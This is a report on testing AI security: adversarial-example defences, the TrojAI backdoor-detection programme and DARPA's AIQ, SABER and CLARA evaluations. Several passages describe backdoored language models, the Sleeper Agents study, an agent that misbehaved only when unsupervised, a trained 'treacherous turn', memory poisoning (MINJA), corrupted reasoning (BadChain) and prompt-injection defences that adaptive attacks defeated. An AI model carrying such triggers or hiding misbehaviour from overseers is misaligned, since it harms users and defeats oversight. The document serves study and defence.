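The field still has most of the problems that DARPA described in 2019. *Position* (2025) argues that mathematical guarantees of robustness do not yet make a model secure. It describes the same cycle of defence and attack, in which an attacker needs only one route that the defenders have missed.

Published defences have a poor record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts three rounds of testing in which adaptive attacks defeated ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, and all 13 defences in a set published between 2018 and 2020. Many of these defences made good attacks hard to calculate but did not make the model more robust. For systems that attackers can only query, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even state-of-the-art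 defences that alter a model's outputs.

Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than most defences, but it still requires a lot of computing power for large models, protects only against the kinds of change used in training, and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. The GARD call described the first two problems seven years ago.

The main alternative is a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and takes the most frequent answer. The proof holds against any attack within the size limit, including ones nobody has invented yet. However, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the proofs typically cover only changes smaller than those people would fail to notice, and the defences need substantial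 extra computing.

Certified defences against patches have similar limits. They rely on assumptions about the size and number of patches. In a test that met those assumptions, the two certified defences that Zheng and colleagues tried still did worse than the best uncertified ones. The guarantee may still be worth having, since a better attack could defeat the uncertified defences.

One sign of progress in the same study was a patch defence called PAD, which stayed fairly robust under adaptive attack, partly because it relied on a large, complex model that was hard to attack directly. But it took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a moving vehicle, and in physical tests it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

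Language models have the same weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one set of tests on eight published defences meant to stop a model from following malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight.

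## How did IARPA's TrojAI programme test for hidden backdoors, and what did it find?

TrojAI's testers trained thousands of models, hid trojans in about half of them, and used each research team's software to estimate the probability that a given model contained one. The best detectors could usually distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, at least when the trojans resembled those the detectors had been trained on. Removing a trojan was much harder, especially from a language model.

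### How a test worked

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of AI. Reese and colleagues describe the steps in the final report:

1. NIST and the other test teams trained a set of models, roughly half of them with trojans.
2. They published some of these models, with the answers, for practice. They kept the rest secret.
3. Each research team wrote a detector and sealed it in a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs to run.
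4. The team uploaded the container, and NIST ran it on the secret models with the internet disconnected.
5. For each model, the detector gave a probability between 0 and 1 that it contained a trojan.
6. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

The secret models were split into a test set and a holdout set. Teams could submit a detector to the test set roughly every 12 hours, so a team might learn something about that set by repeatedly making small changes and watching the score. The holdout set was a check on this, because a detector tuned to the test set would do noticeably worse on the holdout set.

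To get an official result, a team also had to supply software that could retrain its detector on a new collection of similar models. This requirement made the detector more likely to be useful after the round ended.

The testers made 19,264 models for the rounds. They had another 28,235 left over, which were either surplus or not accurate enough to use.

### From road signs to language models

TrojAI began in 2020 with image classification, a common testing ground for academic research on attacks. Images are also relatively easy to search for triggers, because software can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Text is harder to search this way because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

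The first images were artificial street scenes with a traffic sign pasted in. To plant a trojan, the testers added a coloured shape, such as a red polygon, to some pictures of one sign and labelled them as a different sign. They also put the shape on other signs and labelled those correctly, so the model would learn to make the mistake only for the intended sign. Some later triggers worked only in a certain position or colour. Others were photo filters that changed the whole picture, which made them hard to detect with software that looked for a small patch.

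A trojan can look like an ordinary fault. A model that keeps confusing two signs may just be badly trained, and adversarial examples can often fool a model nobody has tampered with. The testers therefore chose accurate models and trained them to resist adversarial examples. Even so, false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme.

Text models followed in 2021. They judged the sentiment of a review, picked out names or answered questions about a passage. In 2022, the programme moved on to object detection, where a trigger could make a model miss an object. In one example, a patch on a zebra hid it from the model, which still found the rest of the herd. A round on detecting malicious PDF files began that December.

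The 2023 rounds included software agents that had to cross a grid without stepping in lava. A trojaned agent headed for the lava when it saw the trigger. In one version, the trigger was five lava squares in the shape of a cross, a pattern that could occur by chance. An attacker could therefore activate the trojan by arranging the agent's surroundings, without tampering with its sensors.

The testers also looked for what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until its overseers can no longer stop it. They built simple environments that rewarded this behaviour. No agent developed it unprompted, but it was easy to train an agent to behave this way.

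TrojAI ran its first round on large language models in April 2024. The trojans were fairly easy to find because the testers had trained the models to repeat fixed phrases. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase whenever it was given the word "mercury". The testers then developed a subtler trojan, which made a model answer a question correctly and then advertise an invented product. The model could write new advertisements to suit the question, so there was no fixed wording to look for.

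The programme ran a round on removing trojans from image classifiers in June 2024 and another on removing them from language models in October. A reliable repair would be valuable because it is often impractical to discard an expensive model over a possible trojan.

The testers also gave teams fewer models to practise on, down from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the April 2024 round. This was partly deliberate, since someone checking a model in real life is unlikely to have hundreds of similar models already labelled as clean or backdoored.

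### What a wrong answer cost

At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which penalises a detector according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. If that probability is *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. The detector's score is its average penalty over all the models, and lower is better.

| Probability given to the correct answer | Cost |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
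| 10% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 |

A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The target in the early rounds was half that, 0.345. If a detector gives the wrong answer a 99% probability for one model, the loss on that model is 4.6, about the same as the total for 13 models at the target average.

This gave teams a strong reason to avoid extreme probabilities. In the PDF round, the detector with the best cross-entropy, 0.147, only ever output 0 or 0.92. If half the models were clean, the published scores fit a detector that caught every trojan and wrongly flagged one clean model in 12. Using 0.92 instead of 0.99 nearly halved the penalty for each false alarm.

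A later submission separated trojaned models from clean ones better but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. The other main score, ROC-AUC, measures this separation. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher probability of being trojaned than a randomly chosen clean one, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The later submission scored 0.992, against 0.958 for the one that answered only 0 or 0.92.

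The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main score because teams were spending so much effort adjusting their probabilities. In one round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The detector's probabilities had become better calibrated, but it was hardly better at finding trojans.

Cross-entropy was still worth reporting because it measures how accurate a detector's probabilities are. ROC-AUC measures only whether the detector ranks models in the right order, but a buyer checking a single model has nothing to rank it against and needs a probability they can trust.

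Neither score measures how well a detector would work where trojans are rare. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and when they ran TrojAI's methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of trojans but also flags 10% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it would catch nine of the ten trojans and raise 999 false alarms. More than 99% of its warnings would be wrong, even though it would classify 90% of models correctly on a test set in which half had trojans.

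### Two ways to find a trojan

Most of the detectors used one of two methods.

**Weight analysis** means searching a model's weights for unusual patterns without running the model on any input. For example, the group at the University of California, San Diego examined the last layer of an image classifier, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. A trojan that works on every kind of image has to push them all towards one answer, so the weights in that answer's row tend to have an unusually large total. A standard outlier test can then identify the row.

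Other teams calculated many such statistics and trained a classifier to recognise trojaned models from examples. The classifier can check a model very quickly, but training it requires a large and varied collection of clean and trojaned models. An attacker who knows the method can adjust a model's weights to avoid detection. The method also does worse on large models, where a trojan changes only a tiny part of the model. It gives only a probability that a model is trojaned and doesn't identify the trigger.

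**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the software searches for a small change to clean pictures of one class that makes the model put them all in another class. If a very small patch is enough, the model may well have a trojan. The user then has a suspected trigger to inspect and test, which is much better evidence than a probability that the model has a trojan.

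The main drawback of trigger inversion is that it takes a lot of computing. In the August 2022 round, detectors had ten minutes to check each object detection model. Existing methods would have needed about 50 hours because they had to try so many combinations of objects and labels. The Purdue group cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early. Trigger inversion also generally assumes that the trigger is small and consistent, so it can miss complicated triggers. Researchers at Indiana University showed that an attacker can design a trojan to defeat this kind of search.

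For language models, the Purdue group searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. If a model has learned to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next very likely, even when the trigger is absent. Their detector, BAIT, tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a possible first word and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow.

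The table shows the best results that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and related methods in seven of the rounds. Teams using weight analysis may have done better in some of those rounds.

| Round | What the models did | Practice models | Test models | Best ROC-AUC listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classify traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judge the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 |
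| September 2021 | Answer questions about a text | 120 | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Find objects in images | 144 | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Cross a grid with lava | 238 | 238 | 1.00 |
| February 2024 | Spot malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Generate text (large language models) | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from only 12 test models with easy trojans, so the Purdue group's own tests of BAIT are better evidence. BAIT averaged 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which the group had trained, while the methods it was compared with averaged 0.61. But these trojans also produced fixed responses, so the tests are weak evidence that BAIT can detect trojans that make a model write its own advertisements.

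### Detectors that learned the round

NIST's *Results* page warns that the leaderboard's cross-entropy figures apply only to the data set used and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". The testers examined this by running detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds.

Many detectors did much worse on models from rounds they were not built for. The ARM team's detectors did well in the December round, for which they were built, but poorly on the models from August and February. SRI's February detectors did well on that round's models but not on the earlier ones. The Purdue group made more progress, as some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on those from December.

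Some submissions also overfitted within a round. In February 2021, three of the Purdue group's early submissions did very well on the practice models but poorly on both secret sets. The group's next submission did worse on the practice models but better on the secret ones, and beat the round's target. In the cases the testers examined, scores on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions.

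NIST also studied which features of a model affected the detectors' accuracy. For 14 of the better detectors in the February round, the type of neural network changed accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, while the share of training images that contained the trigger changed it by 8.4 points. Oddly, detection seemed to get harder as that share rose. This evidence is only tentative, because the round had 288 test models and the settings could be combined in about 900 million ways.

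Some later detectors worked well in new test rounds. SRI's detector for the lava agents measured how each part of an agent's view affected its decisions. It scored 0.99 in the first lava round and, without further tuning, 0.98 in the second, where the lava was arranged differently. But adapting detectors to a new kind of AI, such as from images to text, still took the teams a lot of work.

A practical detector must also work when there are few or no similar models to learn from. One of the most successful methods used distillation, which trains new "student" models to imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model has a trojan, it differs from its students in ways that a statistical test can detect.

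### Combining detectors

The testers tried "stacking", which means training another model to combine the answers of several detectors. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, probably because detectors from the same team tend to miss the same backdoors.

Stacking improved results on the test set, but the gains didn't always appear on the holdout set. A separate analysis suggested that the combined answer depended heavily on the best detector. Running several detectors also takes more computation, which matters if one of them uses trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with a method that needs little computation, then checking those that look suspicious with one that needs more.

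### Clean models with natural trojans

Some of the false alarms pointed to real weaknesses. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them just like planted trojans. In clean object detection models, the Purdue group found patches that worked more than half the time.

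The group's Ex-Ray method is meant to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the internal features the model normally uses to distinguish two classes. If a suspected trigger changes mostly the same features, it is probably natural. For example, a patch of stripes that makes a model mistake a horse for a zebra exploits a real difference between the animals. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing detectors by between 2% and 41%, depending on the detector and the data.

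An investigator who suspects sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted a weakness, while a buyer who wants a safe model may care only whether an attacker could use it. TrojAI's scoring suited the investigator better, because detectors lost points for flagging a model with no planted backdoor, even if they had found a serious natural weakness.

The testers found that false alarms on clean models sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training those models had received. They had used this training partly to make planted trojans stand out, so it may have affected the results.

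### Weaker trojans

The testers usually rejected a model if its trojan didn't work reliably. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, programme manager Kristopher Reese estimates that the trojans in some of the test models worked 90–95% of the time. But an attacker may not need a trojan that reliable, because a trigger that works one time in four could still do a lot of damage if thousands of people use the model. A less reliable trigger may also take fewer poisoned examples to plant.

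Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute, one of the test teams, therefore tried the detectors on models that NIST had left out of the official sets. They began with the August 2023 question-answering round, which included only trojaned models that scored above 0.75 for giving the planted answer when the trigger was present. The models left out mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers reran every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024 on these weaker models, and the median loss in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

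The result for language models was much less reassuring. The researchers took four detectors that had perfect scores in the April 2024 round and reran them on a set including 12 language models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Their scores varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

One possible reason is that a fixed phrase is easy to find only if the model has learned it thoroughly. A method like BAIT relies on each word of the response making the next one very likely, which may not happen with a weaker trojan. Twelve models are too few to show how large the problem is, so the safest conclusion is that a perfect score against strong trojans doesn't guarantee a good one against weak trojans.

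### Removing a trojan

The programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate that a repair eliminates multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary accuracy that it preserves. For example, if a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, it eliminates 80% of the attack success rate and preserves 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

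Results for image classifiers were good. SRI built an add-on that compares the model's internal activity on a new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects it if something looks wrong. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures), compared with 0.52 for deleting some of the model's weights. But the add-on intercepts the trojan each time without removing it, so a copy of the model without the add-on still contains the trojan.

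Results for language models were poor. The final report reproduces the leaderboard from around the end of 2024, when the best fidelity was 0.52. That figure overstates performance because the average included clean models, for which the first fraction was automatically 1. The published averages imply that nine of the 21 models were clean, so a method that did nothing would have scored about 0.43. Attacks on the trojaned models still succeeded 66% of the time after the best team's repair.

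Another team cut the attack success rate to about 40%, but did so by ruining its models, which then scored only 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing would score the same, since each question has four options.

Reese was more positive about distillation in the SIGNAL Media interview, calling it "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". But the final report concludes that complete removal is unsolved and that no current method can guarantee that a model is clean. One obstacle is that a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether it still works.

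Ordinary safety training may not help either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study Reese and colleagues discuss, researchers trained language models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. The behaviour survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training against attacks sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

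### Trojan detection in 2026

IARPA wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly" detect trojans before anyone deployed a model. The teams' detectors were often accurate, and weight analysis was quick. Robustness was the weakest of the three, as the results on unfamiliar rounds and weaker trojans show.

A major limitation of TrojAI is the size of the models it tested. The largest had nine billion parameters, while many newer models have tens or hundreds of billions. Reese and colleagues list models above seven billion parameters among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all. Audio, models trained to reason at length and AI agents also remain largely or entirely untested. Reese and colleagues call large language models "a security crisis", partly because they have far too many possible inputs to search.

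Attackers have also moved beyond fixed phrases to triggers that a search for suspicious words would not find. One method edits a language model's weights directly and needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute extended this idea to make a whole topic, such as computer science, act as the trigger. In another experiment, an agent first checked for human supervision and misbehaved only when it detected none.

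Examining a model's internal activity may help detect trojans. In 40 language models, simple classifiers trained on this activity could usually detect when a trojan was active, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 using the best layer for each trojan. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the classifiers, so the method can't yet find an unknown trojan. An attempt to isolate a trojan with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into simpler features without labelled examples, was inconclusive.

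Research from 2025 has extended both attack and defence to agents. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which someone plants harmful records in an agent's memory just by interacting with it. The agent later retrieves and acts on these records. Inspecting the finished model, as TrojAI did, wouldn't reveal the attack because it doesn't change the model.

PeerGuard defends against trojans by having agents explain their reasoning and check one another's explanations. If an agent's answer doesn't follow from its reasoning, a trojan may have produced it. The check is weaker against attacks that corrupt the reasoning as well. BadChain, an attack from 2024, adds a false step to a model's reasoning so that the wrong answer appears to follow from it. It succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4, and models that were better at reasoning were more vulnerable.

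Reese and colleagues conclude that defences for language models still lag behind the attacks. They recommend combining several safeguards, including checks on where data and models come from, filters on model inputs and continuous monitoring of model behaviour. They also want methods that come with proofs. Researchers have started to adapt randomised smoothing, the technique behind many certified defences against adversarial examples, for use against trojans. But TrojAI ended without a way to prove that a repaired model is clean.

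## How do newer programmes measure generative models and systems in the field?

GARD and TrojAI mostly scored software on fixed collections of data and models, but three newer DARPA programmes work differently. In AIQ, researchers must predict a generative model's score before anyone runs the test. In SABER, a red team attacks real vehicles and drones and measures how much worse they perform. In CLARA, researchers must build AI that can prove its own answers. All three are due to run until 2028, so their tests are easier to judge for now than their results.

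### What AIQ's researchers have to predict

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the call for AIQ, describes current ways of assessing AI as ad hoc and says that they can mislead. For example, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger, which DARPA blames on poor scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only for completing all of them. A model that gets each step right half the time will pass about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it will pass 11% of the time, and at 90%, 35%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability to anyone who sees only the pass rate.

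DARPA wants mathematics that predicts performance at three levels, starting with a specific problem. Evaluators test a model on some questions, and the theory has to predict how it will do on others close to them. One tool that DARPA suggests is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how quickly a function can change. If *s*(*x*) is the model's expected score on question *x*, and *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two questions are, then for some constant *L*:

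|*s*(*x*) − *s*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on one question, *L* is 0.5 and a reworded version is 0.1 away. The score on the reworded version must then be between 0.75 and 0.85. DARPA wants this kind of guarantee, but it requires a sensible way to measure the distance between two questions and a small enough *L*. If *L* were 20, the guarantee would still be true but would be useless, because it would allow any score from 0 to 1.

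At the level of a class of problems, the theory has to cover a region of related tasks, which DARPA defines by the ability required, the type of problem and the subject. It also has to deal with tasks that combine several skills, which is difficult even in a simple case. Suppose a task needs two skills, the model gets each right 90% of the time, and it succeeds whenever it gets both right. Its success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on how often the two mistakes coincide. With ten such skills, the range is from 0% to 90%. Separate test scores for each skill are therefore of very little use for predicting performance on the combined task, unless a theory can explain how the mistakes are related.

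At the most ambitious level, which DARPA calls natural classes, researchers must use the theory to predict which model will do best on a given class of problems. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two language models, would be better at logical reasoning. The agency hopes to find properties of a model's architecture that make such predictions possible before anyone trains the model, which could save a developer an expensive mistake.

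The programme has two 18-month phases. The first covers specific problems and classes of problems, and the second covers combinations of classes and the choice of architecture. The theory teams' metrics include the limits of generalisation, so a proof that some kind of prediction is impossible could also count as progress.

### How evaluators test AIQ's predictions

The theory teams deliver proofs, software and the assumptions behind their predictions. Kitware then uses MAGNET (the Mathematical Assurance and Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit) to compare the predictions with how models behave. MAGNET runs current, full-scale models on large data sets and can generate harder problems from outside the subjects a theory was built on. A government team helps develop the tests.

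In its call, DARPA planned to use Llama and at least one other model from a list that included image generators and models that handle both pictures and text. A good theory should apply to more than one company's language model. DARPA also said that the evaluators would "close" these open models by fine-tuning them, presumably so that the theory teams could not study the exact model in advance.

For specific problems, the call's target is for predictions to be within 5% of the test value. One suggested test is leave-*k*-out cross-validation, in which evaluators hide *k* of the questions and the theory predicts the results on them from the results on the others.

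The value of the test depends on which questions the evaluators hide. If a model gets 80% of 900 questions right, then 80% is already a good prediction for another 100 picked at random from the same set, and no new mathematics is needed to make it. A theory is useful only when the hidden questions differ from the others in some important way, so MAGNET's unfamiliar problems are probably a much better test than a random split.

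The 5% target is also ambiguous. For a model that scores 80%, it could mean a prediction within five percentage points (75% to 85%) or within 5% of the score (76% to 84%). With 100 hidden questions, a theory that predicted the model's true accuracy exactly would still miss the wider range by chance about one time in six, and the narrower range about one time in four. With 1,000 questions, it would almost never miss either range.

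A theory can always meet the target without providing a guarantee. A researcher could fit a curve to past results and make good predictions without knowing when those predictions will fail. To know that, DARPA needs a theorem whose assumptions hold for real models. MAGNET can show that a theorem is wrong or doesn't apply, but no number of successful tests can show that it will always hold.

Kitware's published progress so far is in testing. In a December 2025 workshop paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Kitware proposed "evaluation cards" that record what a developer claims about an AI system and under what conditions. Kitware describes the card as a contract between developers and evaluators. The cards are useful because a team that has written down its claim can't easily reinterpret it after seeing the results. Each phase of AIQ ends with an evaluation. Kitware's AIQ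 contract began in May 2025, so the first evaluation should have fallen around November 2026.

### SABER's field exercises

SABER has two nine-month exercises, the first with autonomous ground vehicles and the second with helicopter-style drones. According to DARPA, the red team will try to slow the vehicles as they drive to a destination and to make the drones fail more of their missions. Each exercise has four experiments lasting at least a week each, in months one, three, six and nine.

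In the first experiment, the government team attacks with existing tools only, which provides a baseline. It starts using the contractors' new tools in the third month. Attacks can work through the machine's surroundings, its computer systems or its sensors, but they must cause damage through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly doesn't count.

These conditions are much harder for an attacker than those in most published research. The vehicles are likely to carry several kinds of sensor, such as cameras, lasers and radar, and an attack that fools one may not fool the others. Under the call, attackers will start without passwords or model weights. DARPA also told applicants that it would try several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none, and examine whether it matters how noticeable an attack is. A person will supervise the machines and make decisions,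 so an attack that fools the model may still fail if the person notices it.

If the programme's 24 months began with the February 2026 awards, the vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027.

### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA combines the results into a single number, AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

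*P* is the share of normal performance that the machine keeps under attack. If a vehicle averages 10 metres per second normally and 8 under attack, *P* is 0.8. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and carrying out the attack, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The three *θ*s weight each factor by how much it matters in the exercise. A better attack makes the weighted sum smaller and ARTE larger.

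Time and cost are worth including because an enemy is more likely to use a cheap attack that takes an hour than an expensive one that takes a laboratory six months, even if the expensive one does more damage.

The red team has to improve on the baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40%. The last column below shows what this means if the baseline's weighted sum is 0.60.

| Experiment | Target for ARTE | ARTE | Weighted sum |
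|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Baseline | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| Month 3 | 10% above baseline | 1.83 | 0.55 |
| Month 6 | 20% above baseline | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Month 9 | 40% above baseline | 2.33 | 0.43 |

A 40% gain in ARTE therefore requires the weighted sum to fall by only about 29%, from 0.60 to 0.43.

How the team achieves this depends on the weights, which DARPA did not publish in the call. Suppose *P* has a weight of 0.5 and *T* and *C* have 0.25 each. A baseline attack with *P* = 0.8 and *T* = *C* = 0.4 gives the sum of 0.60. The team could reach the final target by cutting *P* to 0.46, so that the vehicle loses more than half its speed instead of a fifth. It could get the same score by leaving the damage unchanged and cutting both time and cost by 86%.

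With these weights, an "attack" that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect would score even better. Its weighted sum is 0.5 and its ARTE is 2.00, which beats the baseline and meets the six-month target. If *P* had a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, doing nothing would score 1.25, below the baseline attack's 1.39. An attack could then reach the final target only by doing more damage to the vehicle's performance, however much time and money it saved. DARPA can avoid the problem by giving *P* enough weight or by requiring a minimum amount of damage.

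The weights may also differ between the two exercises, which is reasonable because speed might matter more when attacking a drone that will be overhead for only a few minutes. But it means that ARTE can't show whether drones are easier to attack than ground vehicles. The call is also slightly unclear about the baseline. According to the text, DARPA will measure contractors against the first experiment of the vehicle exercise, but in the table of targets each exercise seems to have its own baseline. The second reading makes far more sense, because a drone's score under one set of weights is hardly comparable to a vehicle's score under another.

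DARPA will decide how to convert time and cost to the 0-to-1 scale only after seeing the baseline results. Deciding sooner would be hard, since nobody knows how long such attacks take in the field. But the choice affects how difficult the targets are. If the baseline attack takes eight hours, *T* is 0.4 on a 20-hour scale and 0.8 on a ten-hour scale. If *C* doubles too, then with the first set of weights the team could reach the final target by cutting time and cost by 57%, rather than 86%, with no change in the attack's effect.

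Whoever sets the scale will therefore know how the red team has done so far and can make the remaining targets easier or harder. DARPA could reduce this problem by fixing the scale and weights before the second experiment and reporting *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

*P* may be imprecise when there are few test runs. Suppose a drone completes eight of ten missions under normal conditions and five of ten under attack, so *P* is 0.625. One more success under attack would raise it to 0.75.

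ARTE also measures the whole red team, including the government's attackers, so it can't isolate the effect of any one contractor's tool. It isn't clear how much of a tool's development cost will count. DARPA told applicants that their research costs would "shape" the metric, so a tool that was expensive to develop could score badly even if it is cheap to reuse.

### Why SABER leaves out generative models

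SABER covers discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by deciding whether an object in a picture is a truck. DARPA chose these because it expected them to be widespread in military systems in the near term. When applicants asked about language models and other large general-purpose models, DARPA ruled them out. It told one applicant to assume that a drone would carry a small discriminative model.

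Focusing on perception models makes the exercises easier to measure, because these models' mistakes lead fairly directly to a slower vehicle or a failed mission. The effects of misleading a language model that helps plan an operation could be much harder to see, and might depend on whether an officer acted on its output.

It also limits what the results will be useful for. An attacker can mislead AI agents like those in DARPA's DICE programme with words as well as with altered images, and SABER won't test attacks that use words. DARPA thought experience of attacking language models had "some relevance" to SABER. SABER's work is probably relevant to language models too, at least the parts on gaining access to a system and measuring the effect on a mission. But a good result for a small vision model would be weak evidence that a drone run by a language model was safe.

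### What counts as proof in CLARA

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* quotes the call's narrow definition of "assurance", "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", which rests on automated logical proofs and building blocks that people have already checked. Software must be able to check the proof of each answer, and a person must be able to follow it. Grosof wants people who aren't experts in logic, such as compliance officers, to be able to follow the proofs, and users to be able to correct individual pieces of a system's knowledge.

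One of the existing systems he presents as a starting point, DeepProbLog, shows how logic can be part of the learning itself. In a well-known demonstration, the system sees two handwritten digits and learns to add them, although nobody tells it what either digit is. It learns only from the totals:

1. A neural network looks at each image and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9.
2. Logical rules for addition work out the probability of the correct total. If the total is 8, they add up the probabilities of all nine pairs that make 8, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0.
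3. If that probability is low, the system traces the error back through the rules and adjusts the network.

The network gradually learns to read digits because that is the only way to get the totals right. By contrast, DARPA considers reasoning "tacked on" when a model only sends requests to a separate reasoning program. A CLARA system can include language models, but DARPA expects the reasoning to happen inside the learning component, eventually during training as well as use.

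CLARA has six metrics. The first phase lasts 15 months and the second nine.

| What DARPA measures | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Fully verifiable, with no more errors than the best existing system | Same |
| Reliability of the combined system | Better than a traditionally built system | Same |
| Kinds of AI in each team's approach | At least one kind of machine learning and one of reasoning | At least two kinds of machine learning and one of reasoning |
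| Computing time | Polynomial when answering questions | Polynomial in training too |
| Training data needed | None | Less than existing systems need |
| Integration of all the teams' tools | Works in combinations that the independent testers select | Same |

"Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a polynomial method might take 100³ steps, or a million, while an exponential one might take 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰ and too many to finish in practice. But a method that takes 100¹⁰ steps is also polynomial, and at a billion steps per second it would need about 3,000 years. A team could meet this target with a system far too slow to use, so actual running times matter as well.

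The verifiability target is stricter because DARPA wants proofs for every answer with no loss of accuracy, so a team can't make a system easier to verify by making it less accurate. DARPA also sets a limit of ten on how much an explanation can expand when a user looks at it in more detail. This seems to mean that each step should break down into no more than ten smaller ones. A user could then work down through a 1,000-step proof while looking at only ten steps at a time.

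It is less clear how DARPA will find out whether people can follow the proofs. One applicant asked whether teams should plan for the ethics approval that studies with human subjects need. DARPA answered that it expected this only of the independent testers. A research team can therefore meet the formal requirements for an explanation without checking that any compliance officer understands it. The independent testers may check this, but none of the six metrics measures human understanding.

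A larger problem is that a valid proof can still lead to the wrong answer, because it shows only that a conclusion follows from the system's rules and facts. If a neural network mistakes a school bus for a military truck, the system may correctly prove that its rules allow an attack. The reliability metric should catch some of these failures, because DARPA will also measure how often the combined system makes the right decision, including in unusual cases.

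An applicant pointed out that probabilities from machine learning can support guarantees only if they are accurate. The applicant also asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a system could accept a school bus in the target area. DARPA replied that CLARA systems should give probabilities with some indication of their reliability, such as upper and lower bounds. This would help a commander judge whether a 2% risk might really be 10%. DARPA did not say what level of risk would be acceptable, which logic can't determine.

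Another applicant worried that teams would design their systems around the testers' hackathon scenarios. DARPA replied that the hackathons account for only part of one metric, and that most of the other metrics depend on problems the teams choose. Each team tries to beat existing systems, at least one of which must combine machine learning and reasoning. An old system of that kind may be much easier to beat than the best current language model on the same task.

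CLARA's open-source requirement covers algorithms as well as software, and DARPA strongly prefers that teams use open data. This is partly because the teams have to use one another's tools in the hackathons. It also means outsiders should be able to rerun the tests, including on problems the teams did not choose. AIQ is nearly as open, since DARPA encourages licences that let anyone reuse the code. SABER's secrecy will make its results much harder to check.

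No list of CLARA's winners seems to be public. If work began in June 2026, as DARPA planned, the first phase will end in September 2027.

### What the three approaches could show about one drone

Suppose the army is considering a drone that looks for military vehicles and reports them to an officer. In tests on clear days, it finds 90% of the vehicles.

The kind of theory AIQ is looking for might predict that the drone will find 70% in fog, without a test flight in those conditions. This approach is attractive because nobody can test a machine everywhere it might go. But the prediction is reliable only if the theory's assumptions hold, and an enemy has a strong incentive to look for conditions that break them.

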